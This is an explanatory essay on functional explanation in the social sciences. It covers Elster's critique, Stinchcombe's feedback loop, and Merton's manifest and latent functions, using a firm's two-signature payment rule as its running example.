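# When an organization's survival explains its features: functional explanation and the demand for a feedback mechanism

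## What it means to explain a trait by its effects

A functional explanation accounts for the existence or persistence of something by its benefit to someone or something. Social scientists have offered such explanations since the nineteenth century, for example that the division of labour exists because it holds society together, or that the state exists because it serves the ruling class. In *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science*, the philosopher Harold Kincaid observes that social scientists find these explanations irresistible, though critics find them mysterious. He adds that the purposes in them usually belong to a society or group rather than to any individual.

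In an organization, the trait to be explained is a lasting feature such as a rule, a structure or a routine. The benefit is very often survival, so people say the organization has the trait because it helps the organization last.

### One rule, three explanations

Imagine a firm with a two-signature rule, which requires a second person to approve every payment. A new employee asks why the firm has the rule. One colleague says the founder copied it from a previous employer. Another says the managers wanted to stop fraud. A third says that firms with the rule last longer than firms without it.

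The founder's copying is a cause, an earlier event that brought the rule about, and it would explain the rule just as well if the rule were useless. The answer about fraud is intentional because it explains the rule by what the managers wanted and what they believed the rule would do. Only the answer about lasting longer is functional, because it relies on what the rule actually does for a firm. All three answers can be true of the same firm.

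The social theorist Jon Elster, the best-known critic of functional explanation, thinks that every explanation is ultimately causal. In *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), he writes that to explain a phenomenon is to cite an earlier phenomenon that caused it, and that an intention can be such a cause. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, replying to students in the University of Wisconsin's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), suggested that Elster's labels would be clearer as "simple causal", "causal-intentional" and "causal-functional". Wright also noted that intentional explanations rely on anticipated effects, while functional explanations rely on actual effects.

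Suppose the second signer approves everything unread, so the rule has never stopped a fraud. The managers' hope still explains why they introduced the rule, but the functional explanation fails, at least for fraud, because the rule doesn't prevent any. Or suppose the founder copied the rule without thinking, and it has blocked a forged invoice every year since. The functional explanation is then at least a candidate, because the rule has a real benefit, though nobody intended it.

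### How an effect can explain what produces it

The functional answer seems to run backwards in time. In *The Strangeness of Functions*, the philosopher Justin Garson (2019) illustrates the problem with zebras. On one biological hypothesis, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. But a zebra must have stripes before they can deter anything, so the hypothesis puts the effect before the cause if we read it as an ordinary causal claim. Philosophers call this the problem of backwards causation. The two-signature rule raises the same problem, since the firm must have the rule before the rule can stop a fraud.

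Explanations that appeal to intentions avoid the problem, because the intention comes before the action. In Garson's example, a person swallows *Lactobacillus*, a beneficial bacterium, because they believe it will help their digestion. The managers' expectation that the rule would stop fraud likewise came before the rule. But zebras didn't plan their stripes, and the claim that firms with the rule last longer doesn't refer to anyone's plan.

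In *Further thoughts on Marxism, functionalism and game theory* (1986), Elster solves the puzzle by requiring that the thing explained be a pattern of behaviour, not a one-off event. Behaviour at one time has consequences that sustain similar behaviour later, through a causal process called the feedback mechanism.

Suppose the firm adopted the two-signature rule in 2005. In 2011 the second signer refused a forged invoice large enough to bankrupt the firm, and in 2012 the firm was still in business and still required two signatures. The refusal came too late to cause the rule's adoption in 2005, but it helps explain why the rule was still in use in 2012.

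The solution also limits what the explanation covers. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025) stress in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* that selection works on variety that already exists. It cannot explain how a trait first arose. Somebody had to invent the two-signature rule, copy it or stumble on it before it could save a firm. The functional explanation is therefore compatible with the story about the founder, and it needs some story of that sort to account for the rule's origin.

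Garson draws a distinction that also applies to the employee's question. One can ask why a particular individual has a trait, or why most members of a population have it. "Firms with the rule last longer" mainly answers the question about the population. Suppose a hundred firms open, fifty with the rule and fifty without, and that after twenty years forty with the rule and twenty without it remain. The share of firms with the rule has risen from a half to two thirds, although no firm has changed its rules. That explains why a firm picked at random today probably has the rule. It explains less about why any single firm has it, since a surviving firm may have had the rule from its first day because the founder copied it.

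Natural selection provides biology's model case of explaining a trait by its effects. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, defines it as the differential reproduction of genes and gene combinations. This process is mechanistic and involves no foresight, yet it accounts for the structures in living things that seem directed to an end.

Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), gives a deliberately simplified account of the steps:

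1. Mutations occur at random relative to what the organism needs. Elster compares them to misprints: breaking the typesetter's glasses will produce more misprints, but it won't selectively produce the ones that correct the book's factual errors.
2. If a mutation raises the reproductive capacity of the organism that carries it, that organism leaves more descendants than others do, and the mutation spreads until the whole population has it. Otherwise the mutation fails to spread.
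3. Each mutation that spreads changes which further mutations would be beneficial.
4. The population goes on improving by small steps until every available step would be a step down, and there it stops. Elster calls this point a local maximum. It need not be the best state the organism could be in.

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa use white fur in the Arctic as an example of a trait explained by its effects. White fur makes an animal harder to detect. A white animal alive today has that fur because it camouflaged the animal's ancestors, which survived and passed it on. The living animal's own camouflage doesn't explain why it is white.

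### Why a trait is there and how it works

A person can know exactly how the two-signature rule operates without knowing why the firm has it. A clerk prepares the payment, a second person compares the invoice with the order, and the bank releases the money once both approve. That description would be the same whether the founder copied the rule, the managers designed it, or competition eliminated the firms that lacked it.

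Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa base their account of functional argument on this difference between asking why something is there and asking how it works. Their example is a knife that someone uses to tighten loose screws. The knife now tightens screws, and a description of the repair would have to include that, but it isn't why the knife exists or why people keep making knives.

The German sociologist Max Weber asked both how bureaucracy works and why it exists. His chapter on bureaucracy in *The Anthropology of the State* explains how it works by describing its parts: fixed areas of responsibility, a hierarchy in which higher offices supervise lower ones, written files, specialist training, officials who give the job their full working capacity, and general rules that officials can learn. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa quote his answer to the second question, that the decisive reason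 for bureaucracy's advance was its "purely technical superiority" over other forms of organization. Weber (1909) said in a debate in Vienna that this superiority was as clear as that of machine tools over manual work (*Max Weber on Social Bureaucratization*).

The list of parts makes the superiority easier to believe, but it doesn't show how that superiority caused this form of administration to spread. Perhaps rulers noticed that their neighbours' tax offices worked better and imitated them, or perhaps states with worse administration lost their wars. A list of what makes an office efficient is consistent with either history.

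In 1895 Émile Durkheim, the French founder of academic sociology, argued in *Rules for the Explanation of Social Facts* that showing a fact is useful does not explain how it arose or why it is what it is. He held that sociologists should study the cause of a social fact separately from the function it fulfils, and should normally start with the cause. One of his examples is the rule of Roman law that marriage to the mother establishes the father's rights over her children, which the French code kept in essentially the same form. In Rome the rule safeguarded the father's property rights over the children, but by Durkheim's day it mainly protected the children's own rights. Anyone who inferred its origin from its current use would be wrong. Durkheim added that some practices have lost all their usefulness and continue from habit alone.

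Durkheim still thought usefulness mattered. A useless practice takes effort and brings no benefit, so it is in effect harmful. If most social practices were like that, society would put in more effort than it got back and could not survive. He concludes that a social fact generally has to be useful to persist. This is a claim about persistence, not origin, and it is close to what the third colleague says about the firm. But because the argument is about practices as a whole, it gives a reason to doubt that *most* of a firm's rules are useless and leaves open whether the two-signature rule is one of the exceptions.

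### From Durkheim to Elster

Durkheim also left sociology the picture of society as an organism whose parts keep the whole alive. Talcott Parsons, the American theorist most closely associated with mid-twentieth-century functionalism, applied this picture widely. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa recount that he compared social systems to warm-blooded animals that keep their temperature steady, and interpreted all sorts of social arrangements as responses to the system's survival needs.

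Robert Merton worked in the same tradition but rejected the assumptions that the parts of a society always fit together, that every part does something vital and that no part is replaceable. He also thought that sociologists kept confusing people's motives with the consequences of what they do. *Manifest and Latent Functions* (Merton, 1957) introduced two terms to separate them. A manifest function is an intended consequence that helps a specified unit (a person, group or society) adapt. A latent function is a helpful consequence that people neither intended nor recognized. Stopping fraud would be a manifest function of the two-signature rule. Suppose second signers also happen to learn the business from the invoices they check, so that the firm always has someone ready to step in when a manager leaves. If nobody has noticed this, it is a latent function of the rule.

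Merton's own example is the rain ceremonies of the Hopi people of the American Southwest. The ceremonies don't produce rain, and outsiders had dismissed them as superstition or inertia. Merton replied that they bring the scattered members of the group together and may strengthen its identity. He may well be right, but this only identifies an effect. To explain why the ceremonies persist, he would also have to show how a stronger group identity leads people to hold them again, which he doesn't do in his discussion of the Hopi.

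By then functionalism faced several objections. Critics of Parsons complained that his theory ignored history, could not account for social change and tacitly endorsed the status quo. The philosopher Carl Hempel, as Garson reports, objected on logical grounds that knowing what an item does gives no adequate grounds for expecting that item instead of one of its alternatives. A firm that needs protection against fraud could hire an auditor or cap the size of payments instead of requiring two signatures, so the need alone is not enough to predict the two-signature rule. Functionalism eventually fell so far out of favour that the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described the word as an insult.

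The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe defended functional explanation without the grand theory. In *Constructing Social Theories* (1968) he defined a functional explanation as one in which the consequences of a behaviour or arrangement are essential elements of its causes, and he laid out the causal loop this requires. In a passage that one of Wright's students quotes, he called such explanations "merely a special case of causal theory", and researchers can test them against the facts like any others.

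Elster's attack began in 1979, and much of it concerns the burden of proof. Elster grants that a biologist may presume that a feature of an organism has a function until someone shows otherwise, because natural selection is a general mechanism that justifies the presumption. Societies have no such general mechanism, so nobody may infer that the latent functions of a structure typically keep it in place. A functional explanation can still be right in a particular case, but the person who proposes it has to show that it is. Elster named Durkheim and Merton among the great minds whom biological analogies had misled.

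Elster has not softened his position much since. In 2007 he wrote that, with very few exceptions, the social sciences cannot rely on functional explanation, and he rejected the idea that tipping norms exist because customers can monitor waiters more efficiently than owners can. The political philosopher Brian Barry agreed with the core of the criticism in his 1983 London Review of Books review of Elster's *Explaining Technical Change*. Barry argued that a functional claim on its own is not an explanation, though it can become one once we can see how the consequences feed back to produce the outcome.

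Firms are a hard case for a sceptic. Elster, as Wright reads him, accepts that market competition may act on firms somewhat as natural selection acts on organisms, since firms with more profitable attributes are more likely to survive. So the third colleague could be right about the two-signature rule. But its twenty years of use don't settle the matter, because the rule could have lasted that long whether it saved the firm from ruinous frauds or wasted ten minutes a day in a firm rich enough to absorb the loss. We still need a way to tell when a trait persists because it helps the organization survive and when its persistence shows only that it has not yet been fatal.

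## State the claim so that it could turn out false

The third colleague's claim that firms with the two-signature rule last longer leaves a determined defender many ways to explain away contrary evidence. If the rule stopped no frauds last year, the defender could say that it trained junior staff. If the firm gained nothing, the defender could say that its bank did, or the economy as a whole. Before collecting evidence, it is therefore worth specifying what the trait is, what it does and whom it helps, precisely enough that some possible finding would count against the claim.

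### Elster's five conditions

In *Explaining Technical Change*, Elster (1983) offered a schema with three blanks. X is an institution or pattern of behaviour (here, the trait), F is one of its effects, and Z is the group that F helps. On this schema, X's function F for Z explains X if and only if:

1. F is an effect of X.
2. F benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend F.
4. The people in Z do not recognize F, or at least do not recognize that X causes it.
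5. F maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Condition 1 excludes traits that don't do what people credit them with. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa give the example of an amulet against ghosts. No amulet has ever warded off a ghost, so warding off ghosts can't be why people still make them. Organizations have similar traits, such as technology that nobody uses or second signatures that someone gives without reading the invoice. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa also point out that finding no effect is a strong reason to drop the explanation, whereas finding the effect only makes the explanation more plausible. This makes condition 1 an easy place to start. Someone could send the firm a few fake invoices and see whether the second signer ever refuses one.

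Condition 2 excludes neutral and harmful effects and requires the claimant to name a beneficiary. The beneficiary need not be the thing that has the trait. A bulldog's flat face does nothing for the bulldog's survival, as Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa note, but it pleases people, who breed more bulldogs. Similarly, the two-signature rule might benefit a finance department by getting it extra staff at the firm's expense.

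Condition 2 also leaves open what the benefit is relative to. Elster remarked in 1986 that "beneficial" is too vague, while "optimal" may be more than anyone can establish. He asked how one would determine when capitalist relations of production first became optimal for technical progress, or when they will stop being so. Naming an alternative avoids both problems, because someone can check a claim such as "better than one signature".

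Conditions 3 and 4 both concern what people know. Condition 3 rules out the second colleague's answer, that managers introduced the rule to stop fraud. Condition 4 rules out a further case, in which nobody planned the benefit but the people who enjoy it notice it and keep the trait for that reason.

Condition 5 excludes benefits that are real but don't help sustain the feature that produces them. Elster takes an example from the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that the subjects of ancient rulers resigned themselves to their position spontaneously, without manipulation by the rulers. Their resignation was useful to the rulers, who could otherwise have kept power by force. But severe inequality produced both the resignation and its usefulness, so the usefulness doesn't explain the resignation. Similarly, if a firm's bank refuses to process any payment with a single approval, the firm will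 keep its two-signature rule whether or not the rule benefits the firm.

The table fills in the schema for the two-signature rule, with the firm as beneficiary. It covers two possible effects of the rule. One is that it blocks forged invoices, and the other is that it trains people, without anyone noticing, to replace a manager later.

| Condition | F = blocking forged invoices | F = training successors |
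|---|---|---|
| 1. Effect of the rule | Holds if second signers really do refuse forgeries | Holds if second signers learn the business from the invoices |
| 2. Benefits the firm | Holds if the losses avoided exceed the cost of delay | Holds if a manager leaves and a second signer can step in |
| 3. Unintended | Fails if managers adopted the rule for this purpose | Holds |
| 4. Unrecognized | Fails as soon as a signer knowingly refuses a forgery | Holds until somebody notices |
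| 5. Feedback loop | Forgeries bankrupt more of the firms without the rule | Departures ruin more of the firms without the rule |

Oddly, blocking forgeries fails the schema, even though it is the more likely way for the rule to save a firm. Even if the founder copied the rule without thinking about it, so that condition 3 holds, condition 4 fails the first time a signer catches a forger. The obscure effect on training satisfies the schema, provided that the feedback loop is real.

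### Does the benefit have to be hidden?

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think the schema is at fault. They approve of its concrete beneficiary and its demand for a demonstrated mechanism, but they call conditions 3 and 4 "an enormous mistake".

Part of their case is that hardly anything qualifies, because when people repeat a practice year after year, someone almost always intends or recognizes its consequences. The two conditions come from Merton's idea of a latent function, and Merton used "latent" loosely, sometimes for unintended effects and sometimes for effects that were merely unofficial or undisclosed. In his well-known analysis of the American political machine, an illegal organization that also provided public services to its community, many of the people involved knew quite well what they were doing.

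Hidden benefits are also hard to refute. Suppose a researcher asks every manager whether the two-signature rule trains successors, and all of them say no. Condition 4 predicts that answer, so the denials don't count against the claim, even though they come from the people best placed to know. Strictly speaking, condition 4 also adds a way for the explanation to fail, since a single manager who had noticed the benefit would refute it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa add that once a benefit is supposed to be hidden, it becomes easy to speculate about secret agendas, and they think this led a generation of sociologists to regard functional explanations as akin to conspiracy theories.

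Elster's conditions were meant to keep functional explanation separate from intentional explanation. He applied them strictly enough to exclude learning from experience, because a person who learns from a reward has to see what brought it. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs took a less demanding view in a 1982 reply to Elster. In the Spanish translation, *El marxismo funcionalista rehabilitado*, Van Parijs (1986) argues that when people keep or drop habits according to results, somebody has to notice the link between habit and result, however dimly and sporadically, but most people need not be aware of it most of the time.

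A simpler test that preserves Elster's distinction is to ask whether the two-signature rule would eventually disappear if it stopped catching forgeries. If the managers would keep it indefinitely because they still believed in it, their belief explains the rule. If they would notice the losses and drop it, or if firms with the rule would lose their advantage over other firms, the rule's actual effect helps keep it in place, whether or not anyone is aware of that effect.

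Without conditions 3 and 4, the schema requires only that X has the effect F, that F benefits Z, and that F maintains X through a loop that passes through Z. Blocking forgeries is now a candidate function, as it should be. The remaining conditions still exclude the amulet, the idle benefit and the trait that is good for nobody in particular. The claimant loses only the ability to count everyone's ignorance in the claim's favour.

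### Changing the beneficiary or the deadline

The shorter schema works only if the blanks are filled in once and then left unchanged. Elster's main examples of people who kept changing them come from Marxist theories of the state, which hold that the state acts as it does because this serves capitalism.

A participant in Wright's University of Wisconsin seminar summarized the three beneficiaries that Elster found in these theories. The first is the individual capitalist, who wants profit whatever happens. The second is the capitalist class, which may have to restrain the greed of its own members. The third is Capital with a capital C, which may have to distance itself even from the interests of the class to look legitimate. With all three available, no law that a state could pass would count against the theory. A law that raises profits serves the individual capitalist, one that lowers a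 firm's profits serves the class by curbing greed, and one that hurts the whole class gives Capital legitimacy.

Elster found the same looseness in Marx's theory of history. Marxists explain the relations of production (roughly, who owns and controls the means of production) by citing the rate of technical change, a benefit to society in general, but they explain state policy by citing benefits to the ruling class.

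According to Van Parijs, the statement that every institution has hidden benefits for some dominant economic or political structure is vague enough to be trivially true. He says it becomes a much stronger claim when it names a specific structure, such as capitalist relations of production.

A claim can still name a class as the beneficiary, because a class can gain from a measure that no member would take alone. Van Parijs mentions the shortening of the working day. Capitalists could see that it was in their long-run interest, but they were caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain by acting together but each would lose by going first. Workers' demands and struggles played a key part in bringing the change about. But the claimant has to name the class beforehand and accept the result if the class turns out to lose.

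Critics can check a functional explanation more easily when its beneficiary is fixed. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, an essay for the London Review of Books, Elster discusses the theory that divisions of race, religion and language exist because they help the ruling class to divide and conquer. If the ruling class is the beneficiary, the divisions should split the workers and leave the capitalists united. Elster objects that they sometimes split both, as when workers and capitalists on a country's periphery side together against those at its centre. This is evidence against the theory only because the theory specifies who should benefit.

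A second way to avoid refutation is to change the time horizon. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster notes that when a state acts against the short-term interests of capitalists, Marxists say it is protecting their long-term interests. "Heads I win, tails you lose," he comments. He thought this habit had made Marxists lose their sense of irony about history, in which societies sometimes produce the very patterns that destroy them. In 1986 he traced the problem to the definition of functional explanation itself, which lets claimants stop following the chain of consequences wherever it is convenient. He conceded that this doesn't let them prove that just anything benefits anything else, but he thought it left them a great deal of leeway.

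Three possible beneficiaries and two time horizons make six ways for a policy to count as beneficial. If the policy is as likely to help as to harm on each of the six, and the six are independent, the chance that it helps on at least one is 1 − (1/2)⁶ = 63/64, or about 98 per cent. Real interests overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a claimant who may choose among the six after seeing the results will rarely fail to find a benefit.

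"Long run" is also ambiguous. Elster complained in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982) that it can refer to permanent effects rather than temporary ones, or to one kind of permanent effect rather than another. When a firm introduces the two-signature rule, the confusion passes after the first month, but the loss of ten minutes every day is permanent, and so is the protection against a forgery that may occur only once in several years. "The rule benefits the firm in the long run" could mean that the firm benefits once the confusion is over, or that the rare large saving exceeds the steady small loss. The second claim is much harder to establish.

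Van Parijs accepts that people manipulate the time horizon and the beneficiary to protect their claims. But he denies that long-run functional explanations have to work this way, and says that even an explanation somebody introduced as a dodge may be correct. He is right. To prevent this manipulation, the claimant only has to name the beneficiary and the period before looking at the results.

### Early harm and late benefit

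Elster also argued, more ambitiously, that some long-run explanations fail however carefully one states them. Suppose the state persists because of what its actions do for the capitalist class. If those actions hurt the class now and help it in thirty years, whatever process links the state's survival to the interests of the class should abolish or change the state before the benefits arrive. Only a being with intentions can accept harm now for the sake of a larger benefit later. Anyone who explains the state by the distant benefit must therefore say that somebody planned it, and Elster saw no evidence of such plans. By 1982 he was claiming without qualification that long-run benefits could never prevail over short-run harm without an intentional actor.

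Van Parijs answers with the example of the lapwing, which pretends to be injured to draw a predator away from its nest. This immediately lowers the bird's own chance of survival but later makes its young more likely to live. Natural selection has favoured the behaviour even though lapwings don't plan it. Since Elster had not confined his statement to societies, one such case is enough to refute it.

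A defender of Elster could reply that natural selection never takes a step backwards here. Selection works through the number of surviving descendants, and a lapwing that feigns injury has more of them within a generation. This seems right, but it changes the question to whether the harm removes the trait before the benefit arrives, which depends on the process and on the size of the harm.

An invented example shows the difference. Every firm starts with $30,000 in reserve, and half of the firms have the two-signature rule, which costs them $2,000 a year in delays. Otherwise, every firm breaks even. At the end of the sixth year, a forger sends each firm an invoice for $50,000. The firms with the rule, which has cost them $12,000 by then, refuse the invoice and survive. The others pay it and go bankrupt. The rule had no benefit for almost six years and nobody foresaw the forger, yet only firms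 with the rule remain. If the reserve had been $9,000, the firms with the rule would have run out of money during the fifth year, and the rule would have vanished before it could save any of them.

Elster's argument has more force inside a single firm whose managers review the rule every year. Each time they see its cost and no forgeries, and they may well drop it in the third year. Van Parijs grants that the case is different when people keep or drop a practice according to its results. The late benefit then has to occur, but severe early harm may prevent it. Somebody also has to recognize the benefit, which is very unlikely if it is remote.

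The state Elster had in mind is more like the single firm than the lapwing. Lapwings are numerous, and their young inherit the behaviour that saved them. A Marxist who explains the state by benefits it will bring in thirty years would have to show that a comparable process operates among states, or identify people who were planning that far ahead.

### Four things to explain

A claim can specify an effect, a beneficiary and a deadline and still leave unclear what it explains. "The firm has the rule because it prevents fraud" might be meant to explain how the rule began, why this firm still has it, why so many firms have it, or why it comes back whenever somebody suspends it. Each of these explanations needs different evidence.

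We learn how a trait originated from documents and memories, not from selection. As in Durkheim's example from Roman law, the origin may explain little about why the trait is still there. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa cite the Young Men's Christian Association, which at first focused narrowly on bringing people to religion. It gradually opened its membership to all ages and religions, and its purpose shifted towards building character through exercise and social activities.

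A claim about why a trait persists in one organization is a claim about the occasions when the trait might have been dropped. Did the managers ever consider dropping the two-signature rule, and if so, what stopped them? If they never considered it, the rule may have lasted from habit alone. For example, a firm might keep collecting second signatures after moving to a payment system that blocks forgeries by itself.

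Explaining how common a rule is in a population of firms requires counting how many firms have it at the start, how many close, how many adopt or abandon it, and how many new firms open with it. The effect that spreads a trait may differ from the one its inventor intended. The designers of the air-filled bicycle tyre meant it to reduce vibration, and producers then won over another group of customers by presenting it as a way to go faster.

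Recovery is a trait's capacity to return after a disturbance. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call this kind of correction "persistence", which is easy to confuse with simply lasting. Their model is the thermostat, which has a target temperature, a sensor that detects departures from it and a switch that turns the furnace on or off. A rule can last for twenty years without any such arrangement if nothing disturbs it, so the evidence has to come from disturbances. Suppose a new finance director suspends the two-signature rule to speed up payments. If fraud losses rise and the director restores the rule because of them, its effect on fraud has brought it back. If an auditor restores it because the company handbook requires two signatures, the rule has also recovered, but not because of its effect on fraud. The philosopher Philip Pettit has defended functional explanations as claims about this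 kind of resilience.

### A form to complete

The entries below specify in advance everything that a claimant might be tempted to change later. The right-hand column fills them in for the two-signature rule, using the earlier example of a hundred firms over twenty years. The feedback entry needs an answer, though a rough one is enough for now.

| Entry | Two-signature rule |
|---|---|
| Trait (X) | A second person must approve every payment |
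| What the claim explains: origin, persistence, prevalence or recovery | Prevalence: the share of surviving firms with the rule rose from a half to two thirds |
| Effect (F) | Second signers refuse forged invoices large enough to bankrupt the firm |
| Beneficiary (Z) | The firm itself, and not its managers, its bank or its industry |
| Compared with what | Similar firms that require one signature |
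| Time horizon | Twenty years from opening, with the yearly cost of delay included |
| Feedback mechanism | Forgeries bankrupt more of the firms without the rule, so the share with it rises |
| Findings that would refute the claim | Second signers never refuse a large forgery, or firms without the rule close no more often, or they close more often for reasons unrelated to fraud |

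## Find the feedback mechanism

The completed form traces the spread of the two-signature rule to bankruptcies. But the rule's effect could also keep it in use without any bankruptcies, if managers tighten their checks when fraud losses rise and relax them when losses fall. Bankruptcies would be evidence for the first mechanism and policy changes for the second, so anyone offering the explanation has to say which mechanism is at work before anybody can look for it.

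### Stinchcombe's loop

Stinchcombe described the general form of such mechanisms in 1968, in the third chapter of *Constructing Social Theories*. His loop has four parts:

- The *homeostatic variable* is a quantity that stays roughly steady although something keeps disturbing it.
- The *tension* is whatever disturbs the variable.
- The *structure* is the activity that brings the variable back. This is the trait that needs explaining.
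- The *reverse link* runs from the variable to the structure, so that the structure becomes more active when the variable moves away from its usual level.

One of Stinchcombe's examples is the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's theory of magic. In Faia's account (*Patterns of adaptation*, 1986), an uncertain and dangerous environment makes people anxious, anxious people perform more magic, and the magic calms them. Anxiety is the homeostatic variable, uncertainty is the tension, and the magical ritual is the structure. Faia puts a steam boiler's regulator in the same class. Rising pressure opens a valve, which lowers the pressure.

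For the two-signature rule, the variable is the firm's yearly losses from fraud, the tension is the amount that forgers try to steal, and the structure is the second signers' checking. The reverse link might be the managers' reaction to losses, such as giving second signers more time to check after a bad year.

Linares (2012), in *Funcionalismo, reduccionismo y sistemas cumulativos*, calls the tension a logically necessary part of the scheme. He cites Stinchcombe's argument that if nothing threatens the variable, there is unlikely to be a structure specifically devoted to maintaining it. If a firm requires two signatures but no forger has ever approached it, protection against fraud is a poor explanation of why it still requires them.

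People more often leave out the reverse link. In the seminar papers *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (2004), one student mentions a cereal commercial that cites a study in which children who ate breakfast did better at school. Wright replies that this is only a claim about the effect of eating breakfast. To explain breakfast functionally, one would have to claim that children eat it *because* it has this effect, and show how doing well at school leads to more breakfasts. Likewise, "second signatures reduce fraud" is only a claim about the rule's effect.

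A causal circle isn't enough either, because it can reinforce a change instead of correcting it. Linares recalls Merton's analysis of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which white union members refused to admit black workers and their prejudice produced conditions that strengthened the prejudice. Stinchcombe's loop, by contrast, counteracts disturbances, which is why Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe it as error correction by negative feedback.

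### What the loop predicts

A little algebra shows what to expect if the loop is real. Let T be the amount that forgers try to steal in a year, L the amount the firm loses, and S the hours that second signers spend on checking. Suppose each hour of checking saves an amount a, and managers provide b hours of checking for each unit of loss. Then:

L = T − aS

S = bL

Substituting the second equation into the first gives L = T/(1 + ab), and therefore S = bT/(1 + ab).

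Suppose that each hour saves $1,000 and that managers provide nine hours for every $1,000 lost. If forgers attempt to steal $100,000, the firm settles at 90 hours of checking and $10,000 of losses. If they attempt $200,000, it settles at 180 hours and $20,000. Had the managers kept checking fixed at 90 hours, losses would have risen to $110,000. (The firm reaches these figures only if managers adjust the hours in small steps. If they overreact to each year's losses, checking and losses will swing back and forth.)

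So the structure should grow where the tension is greater. Stinchcombe similarly concludes that societies will concentrate their magic rituals where they have least control over the environment. The variable itself should change much less than the tension does. In the example, an extra $100,000 of attempted fraud adds only $10,000 to losses.

Of the two firms just described, the one that does twice as much checking also loses twice as much money. A researcher who didn't know how much forgers had tried to steal from each firm might wrongly conclude that checking is useless, or even that it encourages fraud. The researcher should instead compare firms that face similar threats but do different amounts of checking.

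Steady losses can mislead people in the opposite way. Losses should barely move when the loop is working, but a manager who sees ten years of steady losses may decide that fraud is no longer a problem and the second signature is unnecessary. The manager would need to know whether attempted fraud has fallen. If it has, checking should have shrunk with it, and if checking has stayed the same despite the fall, something other than fraud is keeping it in place.

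The loop also allows different structures to do the same job, which Stinchcombe called equifinality, a word he took from the psychologist Fritz Heider. Suppose our first firm hires an auditor who stops $80,000 of the $100,000 in attempted fraud. The second signers then face only $20,000, and the same equations give $2,000 of losses and 18 hours of checking, down from 90. If the firm later dismisses the auditor and attempted fraud stays the same, checking should rise back to 90 hours. Such substitutions are good evidence for the loop, because someone who checked invoices from habit would have no reason to check fewer when an auditor arrived.

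The drawback, which Hempel identified, is that fraud explains why the firm has *some* protection but not why it has this one. In Wright's account, the consequence explains the whole set of possible means, and chance may decide which of them people adopt. The founder's habit of copying a previous employer could explain why the firm has this particular protection.

A claimant might try to rule out alternatives by describing the need more narrowly. According to Linares, Van Parijs saw in 1981 why this fails. The more narrowly one defines a need, the fewer alternatives can satisfy it, but the less plausible it is that anyone has that need. Linares gives the example that every organism has to eat, but none has to eat paella. Similarly, every firm may need protection from ruinous fraud, but many arrangements would provide it. Only a second signature can satisfy a "need" for a second signature,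 but no firm needs one in the way an organism needs food.

### What can supply the reverse link

Stinchcombe thought that "a wide variety of social, psychological, and biological processes" could connect the variable back to the structure. One of Wright's students counted five processes on Stinchcombe's list besides natural selection. Another noticed that all but one of them make people tend to repeat a practice they have tried, whatever their reason for trying it, and that the exception could be read as an intentional explanation.

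For the two-signature rule, the link could run through any of these processes:

- **Closure.** Forgeries bankrupt firms without the rule, and firms with it make up a larger share of those that remain. Competition among firms is the standard example of this kind of process.
- **Reward.** A firm tries the rule, has a year without fraud, and keeps it. After a bad year, it changes something.
- **Relief.** Paying large invoices makes managers nervous, and a second signature calms them. This is the same process as in Malinowski's theory of magic, and it could preserve the rule even if second signers never caught a forger.
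- **Deliberate choice.** Managers study the firm's losses, conclude that the rule reduces them, and vote to keep it.

If the rule persists because it relieves managers' worry, its function is to relieve that worry, and protection against fraud is at best a side benefit. The claimant would then have to complete the form again, with relief as the effect and managers as the beneficiary.

Biological natural selection is missing because it explains little here. Linares reports Van Parijs's argument that it cannot explain cultural traits that don't affect how many children people have, and approving invoices presumably doesn't affect that. Selection among whole societies is possible in principle. One suggested example is the incest taboo, which may have kept the societies that adopted it from splitting into smaller groups. But such selection would take an extraordinarily long time, and societies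 often change too fast for it to work.

Stinchcombe also argues in his chapter that where power is unequal, a structure's effects on powerful people count for more, because those people can do more to preserve or abolish it. Suppose that the two-signature rule saves a firm's owners $5,000 a year, but forty clerks each do $200 worth of unpaid extra work because of it. The clerks together lose $8,000, which is more than the owners gain, so the rule would go if everyone's dollars counted equally. But if a dollar to the owners counts twice as much as a dollar to the clerks, the owners' gain weighs 10,000 against the clerks' 8,000, and the rule stays.

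Unequal power explains how a practice can persist even though it plainly hurts some of the people who take part in it. The clerks lose out under the rule, but they can't change it. Linares says that theorists have often explained such cases by attributing intentions to the social system itself, which is a bad explanation and an unnecessary one once unequal power is taken into account.

Explaining a rule's survival by the power of those who benefit from it can be circular, because anyone can cite the rule's survival as proof that its beneficiaries are powerful. The explanation therefore needs separate evidence of their power. For a payment rule, this could include who has the authority to change payment procedures and whose complaints have changed them before.

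### Expected effects and actual effects

Deliberate choice is an awkward item on the list. According to Wright, Stinchcombe treats ordinary explanations by motive as a type of functional explanation, while Elster keeps the two apart. Wright's example is George W. Bush's re-election. If people voted for Bush because of what they expected his policies to do for them, Stinchcombe would call that explanation functional. Elster would call it intentional, because it explains the vote by the effects that voters anticipated.

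Wright thinks Stinchcombe fails to draw an important distinction here between anticipated and actual effects. The two differ whenever people predict wrongly, as when managers rely on a second signer who approves everything without reading it.

Many real cases involve both deliberate choice and feedback. Wright imagines powerful capitalists who push for a policy because they believe it will benefit them. They turn out to be right, see that they were right, and keep supporting the policy. We can explain its survival by their beliefs and strategies, but also by what the policy does for capitalism, with their beliefs as the mechanism. Elster thinks the explanation by beliefs is the real one and the other adds nothing. Wright wasn't completely sure Elster was right.

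His doubt seems justified when results keep correcting people's beliefs. Suppose an organization has five successive finance directors over twenty years. One values the two-signature rule because it looks professional, another because it slows down spending, and a third thinks it pointless and suspends it. Fraud losses then rise, and the third director brings the rule back. Each director's beliefs explain what that director did, but the rise in losses is an important part of why the rule survived five directors with such different ideas.

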